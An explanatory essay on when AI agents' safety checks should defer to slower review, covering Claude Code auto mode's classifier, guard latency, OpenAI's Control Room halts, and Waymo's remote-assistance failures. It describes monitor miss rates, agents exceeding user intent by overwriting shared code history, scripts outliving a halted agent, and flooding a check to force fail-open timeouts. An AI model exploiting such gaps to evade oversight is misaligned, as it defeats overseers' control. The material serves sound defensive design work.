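Suppose a coding agent wants to run a command that deletes a folder, and a fast check estimates a probability p that the deletion is a mistake. Wrongly blocking the command causes a loss of 10, because the agent has to find another way to do its job. Wrongly allowing it causes a loss of 1,000. A review causes a loss of 2 for the reviewer's time and the agent's wait, and the agent holds the command until the review ends.

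Without a review, the agent should block the command when p is above about 0.01. A reviewer who is always right changes the verdict only when the fast path has it wrong. If the fast verdict is to allow the command, a review has a probability p of saving 1,000. If the fast verdict is to block it, a review has a probability 1 − p of saving 10. The agent should defer when

(chance that review changes the verdict) × (loss avoided if it does) > (cost of delay) + (cost of the reviewer)

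With these figures, review is worthwhile when p is between 0.002 and 0.8. This is the value-of-computation rule again, applied to a reviewer's work.

Reviewers sometimes overturn a correct verdict, and the agent has to subtract that harm from the benefit of review. Suppose the reviewer wrongly clears one dangerous command in ten. Reviewing a command that the fast path would block then gains 10(1 − p) and loses 100p. The difference exceeds 2 only if p is below about 0.07, compared with 0.8 for a reviewer that makes no errors. An agent that is fairly sure a command is dangerous should therefore block it without review, unless the reviewer is very reliable.

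C. K. Chow derived the best-known special case in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Chow studied recognition systems that can reject an input, for example by handing an unclear character to a person, and assumed that every error does the same harm. If an error does harm e and a rejection does harm c, the system should reject an input whenever the probability that its best answer is correct is below 1 − c/e. If e is 10 and c is 2, it should reject whenever it is less than 80% sure.

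Horvitz dropped the assumption of equal harm in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). The paper describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and could set up an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing. The expected utility of each choice depends on the probability that the user wants the help, and comparing the three gives two thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower threshold, acted above the upper one, and asked in between. The thresholds need not be centred on 50%, because an unwanted appointment and a missed one may not be equally bad. If asking is annoying enough, there is no probability at which the program should ask.

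Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Safety Sentry*, trained a small model to make a similar choice for language model agents. For each action the agent proposes, the model gives probabilities to "execute", "ask" and "refuse". If "refuse" is the most likely, the action is refused. Otherwise the model divides the probability of "execute" by the combined probability of "execute" and "ask". It lets the action through if the result reaches a threshold, and asks if it doesn't. An operator can raise the threshold to make the agent ask more often without changing which actions are refused.

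On 1,436 test actions, mostly in office and business software, Safety Sentry asked about 5% of the actions it should have let through and let through 5% of those it should have asked about. Claude Opus 4.7, which had no special training for the task, made each error about 14% of the time. Some of Safety Sentry's advantage probably comes from training on labels that followed the same scheme as the test labels. On an email service that was not in its training data, its lead in overall accuracy shrank from 18 points to 4.5, and its rate of needless questions rose to 16%.

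### Why confidence alone is a poor trigger

Chow's rule, which is to defer whenever the fast path is unsure, works only if all errors are about equally bad. In the next table, the loss is fixed at 10 for wrongly blocking an action and 2 for a perfect review, and only the loss from wrongly going ahead varies.

| Action | Loss if wrongly allowed | Review if the probability of a mistake is |
|---|---|---|
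| Edit a file that the user can restore in a moment | 2 | Never worth reviewing |
| Delete a folder with a recent backup | 20 | 10% to 80% |
| Delete a folder with no backup | 1,000 | 0.2% to 80% |
| Delete a customer database | 100,000 | 0.002% to 80% |

If a fast check puts the probability that an action is safe at 95%, the agent should take the second action and send the third to review. The first action needs no review, even if the agent has no idea whether the edit is right. Reversibility matters because it limits the harm a mistake can do.

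It is easy to set a threshold without considering the stakes, as Chen and colleagues did. They found the best-balanced setting for each service by minimizing the sum of needless questions and missing ones, so a missing question about a password counted no more than a needless one. The settings were 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a ticketing system. Although the setting is higher where a mistake would be worse, the differences reflect how the model's scores were distributed on each service. An operator who also counted the harm from a leaked password would set the password manager's threshold even higher.

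A confidence score also reflects only the information the fast path used. Suppose a filter has no information about which folders several teams share. It may assign the same 0.1% chance of a mistake to deleting a private folder and deleting a shared one, so no threshold on that score will separate the two. The fast path can miss personal preferences in the same way. When Chen and colleagues added a note about the user that changed the right answer, such as a wish to confirm anything irreversible, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 56.5%. The accuracy of Safety Sentry, whose training included such notes, fell from 88.4% to 87.0%.

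A designer can compensate for the filter's blind spots by naming kinds of action that always go to slow review, whatever their score. Reviewing a random sample of the actions the filter passed also helps, mainly by showing the designer what the filter misses. The sample itself catches few dangerous actions. If 100,000 passed actions include 100 dangerous ones, a 1% sample will contain about one of them.

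### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user by default before it runs a command or changes a file, and users approve 93% of these requests. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced an auto mode that hands most of these approvals to a language model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design and its errors in unusual detail.

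Many actions skip the model's check. The agent can freely read and search files, and it can edit files inside the user's project, where version control keeps a history of changes for the user to review. These actions either change nothing or can be undone, so they are allowed without an estimate of how likely they are to cause harm. Users can add permissions of their own, but auto mode suspends very broad ones, such as permission to run any shell command, because they would let the most damaging commands skip the check.

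Everything else goes to a quick filter. This includes shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, changes to files outside the project and launching helper agents. The filter is a language model that writes a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to lean towards blocking. Actions it doesn't flag go ahead. When it flags one, the same model reads the same material again, this time reasoning before it answers, and can clear the action. The model can reuse nearly all of its earlier processing of the text, which reduces the computation needed for the second reading.

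Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so the agent couldn't talk the check into a bad decision. In tests, the check missed more actions that went beyond what the user wanted when this material was put back. It missed the fewest when the user's messages were removed as well, but it then blocked things users had plainly asked for.

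After a block, the agent continues working. It receives the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer way rather than work around it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the agent stops and asks the user, or the program ends if no user is present. A false alarm therefore usually leads to just one more attempt, which is a large part of why the design is practical.

### What the second reading gains and loses

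Anthropic measured the errors on real actions by its staff's agents, real actions that had gone too far, and artificial attempts to send private data out.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed | Artificial data leaks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage cut false alarms to about a twentieth and more than doubled the misses. Better reasoning could have made the second effect smaller, but nothing could have reversed it. The reasoning stage sees only what the filter has flagged, so it has no chance to catch a danger that the filter let through. If the filter misses a share m of dangers and the reasoning stage clears a share c of those it receives, the share missed in total is

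m + (1 − m)c

which is never less than m. False alarms work the other way. If the filter flags a share f of harmless actions and the reasoning stage upholds a share k of those flags, the total is fk, which is never more than f.

The published rates imply that the reasoning stage cleared about 95% of the false alarms, but also about 11% of the dangerous actions that the filter had caught and 4% of the data leaks.

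The figures for real dangers are rough because they come from only 52 cases. A 17% miss rate means nine misses, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The check might do better or worse on those.

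Whether a second reading by the reasoning stage is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. If 100 of every 100,000 actions that reach the filter are dangerous, the reasoning stage removes about 8,090 false alarms and adds about 10 misses, or roughly 780 false alarms removed for each miss. If a false alarm wastes a minute, the second reading is worthwhile as long as the average miss does less harm than losing 13 hours of work. Deleting an old branch of code that a colleague can restore may well do less harm than that. Wiping a live database does more, so a flag on that sort of action should go to a person or be left in place.

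The second reading also raises the share of blocks that concern a real danger, from about one in 92 with the filter alone to about one in six with both stages. This gives a user who sees a block some reason to take it seriously.

Anthropic's advice is consistent with these calculations. The company describes auto mode as a large improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all approvals, but arguably a step back for those who carefully review every request.

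### Which design would recover the misses?

The slow path can catch dangerous actions that the filter misses only if it reviews actions the filter has passed. The table compares four designs for the same 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous. The last two rows depend on guesses, because the reasoning stage does not currently review actions the filter passes. They assume that it would wrongly clear 11% of the dangerous actions the filter missed, the same rate as for those the filter caught, and would wrongly block 0.4% of the harmless actions the filter passed.

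| Design | Slow reviews | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 0 | 8,490 | 6.6 |
| Slow review of flagged actions | 8,580 | 400 | 17 |
| Slow review of every action, with the slow verdict final | 100,000 | 770 | 11 |
| Flags stand, and slow review covers everything else | 91,400 | 8,860 | 0.7 |

Reviewing every action would prevent about six of the 17 misses but require nearly 12 times as many slow reviews. Letting either check block an action would prevent almost all 17, but it would bring back every false alarm that the reasoning stage now removes. These estimates are probably optimistic, because if the filter misses a danger, the same model may miss it again on a longer reading.

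A design that needs fewer slow reviews escalates only the passed actions that could do lasting damage. Suppose deletions, forced overwrites and changes to live systems make up 2% of what the filter passes but account for half of its misses. Reviewing them would add about 1,800 reviews and catch about three of the 6.6 misses. Reviewing a random 2% instead would catch about one miss in every 850,000 actions.

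However, more than half of the 17 misses arise in the second reading, and sending more actions to it doesn't help with those. Anthropic found that the model had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the agent would decide to overwrite the shared history of the code. The model would detect the overwrite but take the request as permission and allow it. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the instructions, but found no version that gained more than it lost.

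As with an ambiguous rule, longer reasoning is unlikely to settle what the user meant, but the user can clarify it in a few seconds. In the deferral rule, the chance of a better verdict therefore depends on whom the agent asks. An agent unsure whether it has permission should ask the person who can grant it, which is why Safety Sentry has "ask" as an answer separate from "refuse".

If the agent asked the user about every flag that the reasoning stage clears, it would ask about 780 harmless actions for each dangerous one, which is too many. Asking only about irreversible actions that the user hasn't named would reduce that number while covering the cases where a wrong guess about permission does the most harm.

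### How long guards take

A guard is a program that checks an agent's requests, plans or actions while the agent works. Chen and colleagues timed one guard, Safety Sentry, over 277 steps of an agent running on GPT-5.5. The agent alone took 3.75 seconds a step, and the guard added 1.57 seconds, or 42%. Llama Guard 3, an older classifier that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", took 0.15 seconds. Most of Safety Sentry's extra time goes into writing its reasoning, a justification and, where needed, a question for the user. If a person will read the case, that text may save more time than it takes to write.

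The spread is far wider among guards for robots. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, attached six guards to the same simulated household robot. They gave the robot ordinary tasks to measure delay and false alarms, and gave it disguised harmful requests to measure how often the harm occurred. The table leaves out the sixth guard, a classifier much like Llama Guard. It shows Llama Guard in its best version, which reads the text of the request before the robot plans.

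| Guard | How it decides | Delay per task | Harmful requests carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 48% |
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules | 0.00 s | 36% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | One call to a trained classifier | Under 1 s | 20% |
| RoboGuard | A language model adapts rules to each scene | 7.59 s | 24% |
| MADRA | Several model calls debate the request | 9.72 s | 13% |
| RoboSafe | A language model reasons about each action | 22.81 s | 6% |

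The time a check takes is a poor guide to its quality unless the designer knows both of its error rates. RoboSafe, a slow check, intervened in 93% of the harmful tasks but also stopped 91% of the harmless ones, so it hardly distinguished between the two. A guard that blocked 91% of all requests at random would have cut the harm to about 4% with no delay. Llama Guard took less than a second and intervened in 60% of the harmful tasks and fewer than 3% of the harmless ones.

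A fast guard can also intervene late. AgentSpec's rules take practically no time to run, but they check each action just before the robot performs it. By the time AgentSpec stopped a harmful task, the run had lasted between half as long as an unguarded run and slightly longer than one. Llama Guard checks the request before any planning, and it stopped tasks after 2% to 6% of the time an unguarded run takes. But a late check has more information, because it examines the action the robot is about to take.

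More checking uses more computing as well as more time. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that new monitoring of its own models would add about 20% to the computing it uses (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

### Letting the agent work during the check

An agent can reduce the delay a guard adds by working while the guard runs. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, can check a user's request in two ways. A blocking guard finishes before the agent starts. A parallel guard runs alongside the agent and cancels the run if it finds a problem, but the agent may already have used some of its tools by then. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking when starting the agent is too costly or risky, and running in parallel when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work.

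Suppose the agent reasons for four seconds before its first command. With a two-second guard, a blocking design runs the command after six seconds and a parallel one after four. The parallel design is just as safe here, because the verdict arrives two seconds before the command. If the guard takes five seconds, the parallel design runs the command one second before the verdict arrives, and cancelling the run doesn't undo the command.

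A designer can combine the two by letting the agent read and reason while the guard runs, but holding its first command until the guard finishes. With the five-second guard, the command then runs after five seconds instead of nine. For safety, the check only has to finish before the first action with lasting effects, and the agent's thinking has none.

This doesn't work as well for a check on a particular action, because the check can't begin until the agent has proposed the action. The agent has to hold the action until the check finishes. OpenAI's toolkit does this when an action needs a person's approval. It pauses the run, saves its state, and continues the same run once the person answers, even much later. OpenAI also warns that guards on requests run only for the first agent in a chain, and guards on final answers only for the last. Neither guard checks a dangerous command from an agent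 in the middle, so the check belongs next to the tool that carries out the command.

When a guard breaks down, it gives no verdict, so the software needs a rule for what to do next. In 2025, OpenAI set a separate library of guards to continue by default as if the guard had found nothing, with a stricter setting that reports an error. That default is reasonable for a guard that keeps a customer service agent on topic, but not for one that controls deletions.

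### One check at the end

At 1.57 seconds a step, checking every action adds more than two and a half minutes to a hundred-step task. *AgentDoG 1.5* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a guard that checks only once, just before the agent sends its final reply. The guard reads the whole run, including every tool call and result, and blocks the reply if it judges the run unsafe. Reading the whole run also helps it detect dangers that emerge only from several steps together.

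Liu, Li and colleagues describe the delay as under a second, but that is the time until the guard's first token. The guard writes an analysis along with its judgment, and at the speeds they report, the larger of the two versions they tested takes about 8 to 11 seconds to finish. Running a check of the same length after every step would still take far longer.

On three sets of test cases, the larger version reduced unsafe replies from 9 to 3 out of 16, from 109 to 70 out of 260, and from 33 to 15 out of 35. In all of these cases, the reply itself did the harm, for example by revealing private text. The researchers kept only 35 cases in the third set because in many of the original ones the harm came earlier, from the agent's actions. *AgentDoG 1.5* acknowledges that a check before the reply can't prevent such harm, and recommends adding checks on selected actions and human approval for the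 riskiest ones.

A single late check suits an agent whose work has no outside effect until it answers, such as one that reads documents and writes a summary. If an agent sends emails along the way, a late check mostly shows what went wrong after the emails have been sent.

### Acting first and repairing afterwards

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) goes further and puts the check after the action. After a step that uses a risky tool, the system examines the surroundings to decide whether something has gone wrong. If so, the agent follows written instructions to contain the damage and repair it, such as deleting a copied password file from an open folder. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

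| Agent | Time to detect | Time to repair | Harm lasts about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 6.9 s | 10.5 s | 17 s |
| Simulated household robot | 8.6 s | 22.2 s | 31 s |
| Web browsing | 11.7 s | 25.9 s | 38 s |

The last column is the sum of the other two. It leaves out any harm done before the step was over. For example, anyone who reads the password file in those 17 seconds still has what they read.

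The household agent repaired 134 of the 143 incidents it caused. For the programming agent, though, Xiao and colleagues treated repair as impossible in 18 of 25 kinds of incident, including deleting sensitive files and posting them online. In those cases the system could only prevent a repeat. The system raised no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks, but with so few tasks the true rate could plausibly be 3%.

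Checking afterwards also slowed the agent down, because it still waited for each check before its next step. Harmless tasks took 40% to 44% longer. Xiao and colleagues suggest running a small, fast model alongside the agent, so that the agent pauses only briefly between steps. That would be quicker, but if the pause ended before the check did, the agent could take another step based on a mistake.

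Repairing damage afterward works well for the folder with a recent backup but badly for the customer database. In terms of the deferral rule, a check after the action can avoid only the loss that someone can still undo, and that amount usually shrinks with every second.

### Stopping an agent after an alarm

Some monitors stop the agent once they have enough evidence, rather than holding or repairing individual actions. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that can halt any model operating on the company's research computers. The system stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

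*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统*, a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), attributes the delay to cached permissions. To stop a job, a monitor sends its identity to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software checks its permission and refuses. Old permissions can remain briefly in a cache, so a stop can take up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is working towards an immediate stop. If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request until Control Room recovers.

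An agent that takes 3.75 seconds a step, like the one in Chen and colleagues' timings, can complete nine steps in 35 seconds, and sending an email takes only one step.

Deciding to halt a process can take much longer than halting it. Monitors can pause some jobs directly. But eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's rule in August was to halt a flagged process if nobody had confirmed within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The table shows how much harm a halt would prevent after each delay, assuming the harm begins when the alarm sounds and grows steadily until it is complete.

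| Time for the harm to be complete | Prevented by a stop after 35 s | Prevented by a stop after 30 min 35 s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0% | 0% |
| 1 minute | 42% | 0% |
| 10 minutes | 94% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 99% | 49% |
| 10 hours | 99.9% | 95% |

Stopping an agent prevents harm only if noticing the problem, deciding to stop and halting the agent together take less time than the harm does. A stop that takes 35 seconds may be quick enough for an agent that is gradually working its way into another company's network. But if the agent is about to publish a password, the check has to come before the action.

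Refusing a model's next request also doesn't stop a program it has already started. If an agent has launched a script that deletes files, the script can keep running after the agent is stopped, unless something else shuts it down or keeps it away from anything valuable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from the same month, lists sandboxes, which are closed-off environments for running models, as a layer of protection during research. A sandbox makes a slow stop more useful, because an agent needs more time to do harm outside if it has to break out first.

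## What happens when slow review is late, overloaded or wrong?

The deferral rule treats a reviewer's delay and error rate as fixed, but both can get much worse, sometimes just when many agents need help at once.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it should go and waits until somebody answers. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company set up these confirmations out of caution in the early days of its service.

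The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, and the system kept up for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions for answers, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. One car could stop several times, so this is not a count of stalled cars, although the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes it as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Some stops also had other causes, such as traffic jams. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, but people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

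*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes some of the consequences. An ambulance set out at 5:14 pm and came upon a disabled Waymo car on the way. City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire crew, and a city transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

The hotline was itself a slow path, and it was overloaded too. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on for 53 minutes.

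### How a queue gets out of hand

The long waits came from the queue, and the connection to the cars was probably not the problem. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad.

Suppose one reviewer can handle two requests a minute on average. Requests arrive at random, some take longer than others, and the reviewer answers them in order. In the standard model of such a queue, if λ requests arrive each minute, the average time from request to answer is 1/(2 − λ) minutes.

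| Requests a minute | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 1.5 | 75% | 2 minutes |
| 1.8 | 90% | 5 minutes |
| 1.9 | 95% | 10 minutes |
| 2 | 100% | Keeps growing |

When requests rise from 1 to 1.8 a minute, the reviewer's work grows by 80% but the delay becomes five times as long. The reviewer can't use idle minutes from a quiet spell to handle a later burst, so bursts take longer to clear as quiet spells get rarer.

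Each request also delays the ones behind it. When 1.8 requests arrive a minute, one more adds about 50 minutes of waiting in total, 5 for the car that asks and 45 for the others. At 1 request a minute, it adds only 2. A car that considers only its own delay will therefore ask far too often when the reviewers are busy.

If requests arrive faster than the reviewer can answer, the backlog outlasts the surge. Suppose a reviewer answers two requests a minute and three arrive. After 55 minutes, about 55 requests are waiting, and the last will wait nearly half an hour. If the rate then falls to one a minute, the reviewer needs another 55 minutes to catch up. San Francisco received the most reports of trouble between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. A backlog would produce that pattern, but so would jammed streets that kept the cars from getting home.

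A large team can handle ordinary bursts of requests because cars that need help for unrelated reasons rarely need it all at once. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every 100 minutes, and ten reviewers together can answer 20 requests a minute. The cars send eight requests a minute on average and exceed 20 in only about one minute a week, so the company seems to have more than twice the staff it needs.

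A blackout makes all the cars uncertain for the same reason. If each car then requests a review after every 20 minutes of driving, the fleet starts by sending 40 requests a minute, twice what the reviewers can handle. The queue grows until half the fleet is standing still, waiting for answers. The other half sends only 20 requests a minute, which the reviewers can handle, but each answer now takes 20 minutes.

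The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free one car before they can help the next. Smith also suspects that companies are poor at sorting and assigning requests once there are too many, which would add to the delays. Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". Koopman thinks Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble.

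Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which should help staff act sooner. The company can also now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. This addresses the cause of the surge, but only for blackouts. Waymo also told the city that it had given hotline staff more training and set up a system for prioritizing problems.

Other problems can still stop several cars at once. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its service in the city again in November 2026, after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

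Outsiders cannot easily judge how large a surge Waymo could now handle. In February 2026, it had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Outsiders would also need to know the rate of requests, but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies the office asked, including Waymo, refused to disclose it.

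### The Austin school bus

A prompt answer can still be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the first vehicle to stop was an empty Waymo car coming the other way.

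The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No" after four other vehicles had passed the bus, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Another vehicle followed, and nobody crashed.

The car had already made the right choice, and waiting a little longer would have done almost no harm, but the slow check replaced that safe default with a dangerous action. Waymo says that its cars can reject a remote worker's advice, and the other companies told Markey's office much the same. In its report, the office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on these claims.

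A car can reject bad advice only if it keeps weighing its own evidence after the advice arrives. Suppose the car is 95% sure that a bus is loading children, and remote workers give the wrong answer 2% of the time. If a worker says the bus isn't loading, the probability that it is loading is still 28%. If passing a loading bus does 500 times as much harm as a needless wait, the car should go only when that probability is below 0.2%. Even a second "no" from an independent worker would leave it at 0.8%, so the car should wait for the bus to pull in its stop arms.

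A "yes" doesn't need that scrutiny, because it only keeps the car where it is. The wording of the question could also have made an error harder to catch. It combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were active, so a "no" could mean that either was false. With separate answers, the car could have compared each one with its own camera images.

The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published its account in March 2026. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the agency is also looking into a similar incident in Austin on 25 March.

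Wrong answers may explain only some of these incidents. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes a software fault that could make the cars pass a school bus after slowing or stopping. Waymo said it had finished updating the software in November 2025, but most of the incidents happened after that. In November 2026, the US road safety regulator began investigating whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

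### Reviewers who stop paying attention

People who approve actions all day can stop checking them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid professional testers did programming work with Claude Code and approved or refused its requests to run commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving the request did not run the dangerous command.

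The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, which has a language model check commands, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Auto mode did equally well early and late in the session.

The testers added very little to the automatic check. Auto mode missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the testers and auto mode apparently tended to miss the same commands.

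The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a bad command could not damage anything they cared about, which may have made them careless. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% was also measured across different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quick to approve things from the start. The published comparison covers only misses, so it doesn't show how many harmless commands each side would have stopped. Anthropic also sells the product that did better.

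Evidence from real use also favors auto mode, but it is weaker. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how risky their work was.

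How often people are asked for approval probably affects how often they refuse. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to carry out single actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Plans come up less often and leave more room for disagreement.

Suppose a programmer answers 100 requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. That is one dangerous request every ten working days. If the programmer catches 5% of them, they will stop one every 200 working days and approve the other 19. They therefore get little practice at spotting danger and have little reason to expect it. The operator in Tempe was also a backup who had stopped paying attention, and was streaming a television show when the Uber car required intervention.

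A designer can send people fewer requests and choose the ones more likely to matter. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, which makes sense if such changes are rare enough for the reviewer to read each one properly. The study did not test whether people do better when they see only a few requests. A company could find out by planting harmless test commands among the requests its staff review and counting how many they stop.

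### Giving a driver time to take over

A driver who has been reading can't take control of a car at once. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for handing control back to the driver. It covers systems that drive a car by themselves at up to 130 km/h on roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

When the system reaches a situation it can't handle, it has to prompt the driver to take over, and it switches off any film or game on the car's own displays. It keeps driving in the meantime and may slow down, but it should not normally stop. If the driver doesn't respond, the prompt has to become more insistent within four seconds. After at least ten seconds without a response, the system starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It turns on the hazard lights and brings the car to a stop, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s². The car then stays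 stopped until the driver acts. After a severe failure, the system may begin this manoeuvre immediately.

When the system knows in advance that the driver will need to take over, such as at a motorway exit, it must prompt the driver early enough that the car can still stop before that point if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres during a ten-second wait and another 160 while braking at 4 m/s², so the prompt must come at least 520 metres ahead unless the car slows down first.

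An obstacle may appear much closer than that. If a collision is imminent, the system has to brake as hard as necessary by itself, and may also steer around the obstacle. The driver is therefore never the only protection in an emergency.

Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to respond when an automated car hands them control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on such handovers and cites an earlier analysis in which drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to make their first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake. But averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and within a study, a few drivers usually take far longer than the rest.

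In one of those studies, young drivers who had been reading took 3.6 seconds on average to make a first movement, with a standard deviation of 1.8 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 18% of them would need more than five seconds and fewer than 1% would need more than ten. Drivers may move before they understand the situation, so a safe handover may take longer than these figures suggest.

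Allowing more time helps only up to a point. Liang and colleagues found that drivers tend to overreact when they have too little time, but may ignore a very early request because it can seem like a false alarm. They suggest that the car predict how long the particular driver will need and add a margin. The prediction could be wrong, but the manoeuvre at the end limits the harm.

### What to do when no answer comes

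Every agent that defers to a reviewer needs a timeout rule, which sets how long it waits and what it does if no answer arrives. Blocking the action after a timeout is often called failing closed, and allowing it is called failing open. If no answer arrives, the agent has to decide as it would have without a reviewer.

| Situation | If the agent blocks or waits | If it goes ahead | Safer rule after a timeout |
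|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting old backups | The files take up space | The firm may lose its only copy | Block |
| Halting a job that is overwriting customer records | The firm keeps losing records | Someone may have to restart the job | Allow |
| Passing a stopped school bus | Traffic waits | The car may hit a child | Block |
| Crossing at a dark signal, one car | A few drivers wait | Small risk of a crash | Block for a short time, then allow |
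| Crossing at dark signals, hundreds of cars | Ambulances can't get through | The same small risk for each car | Allow, as at a four-way stop |

The last two rows differ only in how many cars are waiting. Blocking can be safer for each car on its own but still dangerous for a whole fleet, because each additional stopped car does more harm as the streets fill up. A good timeout rule therefore accounts for how many other requests have gone unanswered.

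A fallback is often better than either blocking or allowing an action. Several companies told Markey's office that a car usually pulls over to the side of the road if it can't reach a remote worker in time. The office's report notes that this assumes the car can get there without help. Smith argues that pausing in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't should not count as reaching safety. By that standard, a car that waits in the middle of a junction still needs a fallback.

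An agent can also use the time it has already waited to estimate how much longer an answer will take. Suppose answers normally take a minute on average, but one request in a hundred comes during an overload, when they average 20 minutes. An agent that has just asked should expect to wait a little over a minute. If it has already waited five minutes, an overload is more likely than not, and it should expect to wait about 11 minutes more. If the agent has a safer option than waiting, it should therefore take that option soon after the usual time has passed.

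An attacker may also cause a timeout deliberately by flooding the check with requests. If the agent goes ahead whenever its check times out, the attacker can then get a dangerous action carried out unchecked. If the agent blocks the action instead, the flood stops it from working. When an action could do lasting damage, a stopped agent is usually easier to fix than the damage.

Blocking an action does less harm if the agent can carry on afterwards. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a guard that ended an agent's run as soon as it blocked one action. On three sets of tasks, the guard cut the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe action by 24 to 46 percentage points, but 7% to 44% still did. The agent's success on harmless tasks fell by 3 to 8 points.

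Those losses came from the guard's verdicts, and timeouts would add to them. If a check times out on 1% of actions and each timeout ends the run, an agent will fail to finish about 63% of its hundred-action tasks, even if the tasks are harmless. If a timeout blocks only that action, the agent can retry it or do something else while it waits.
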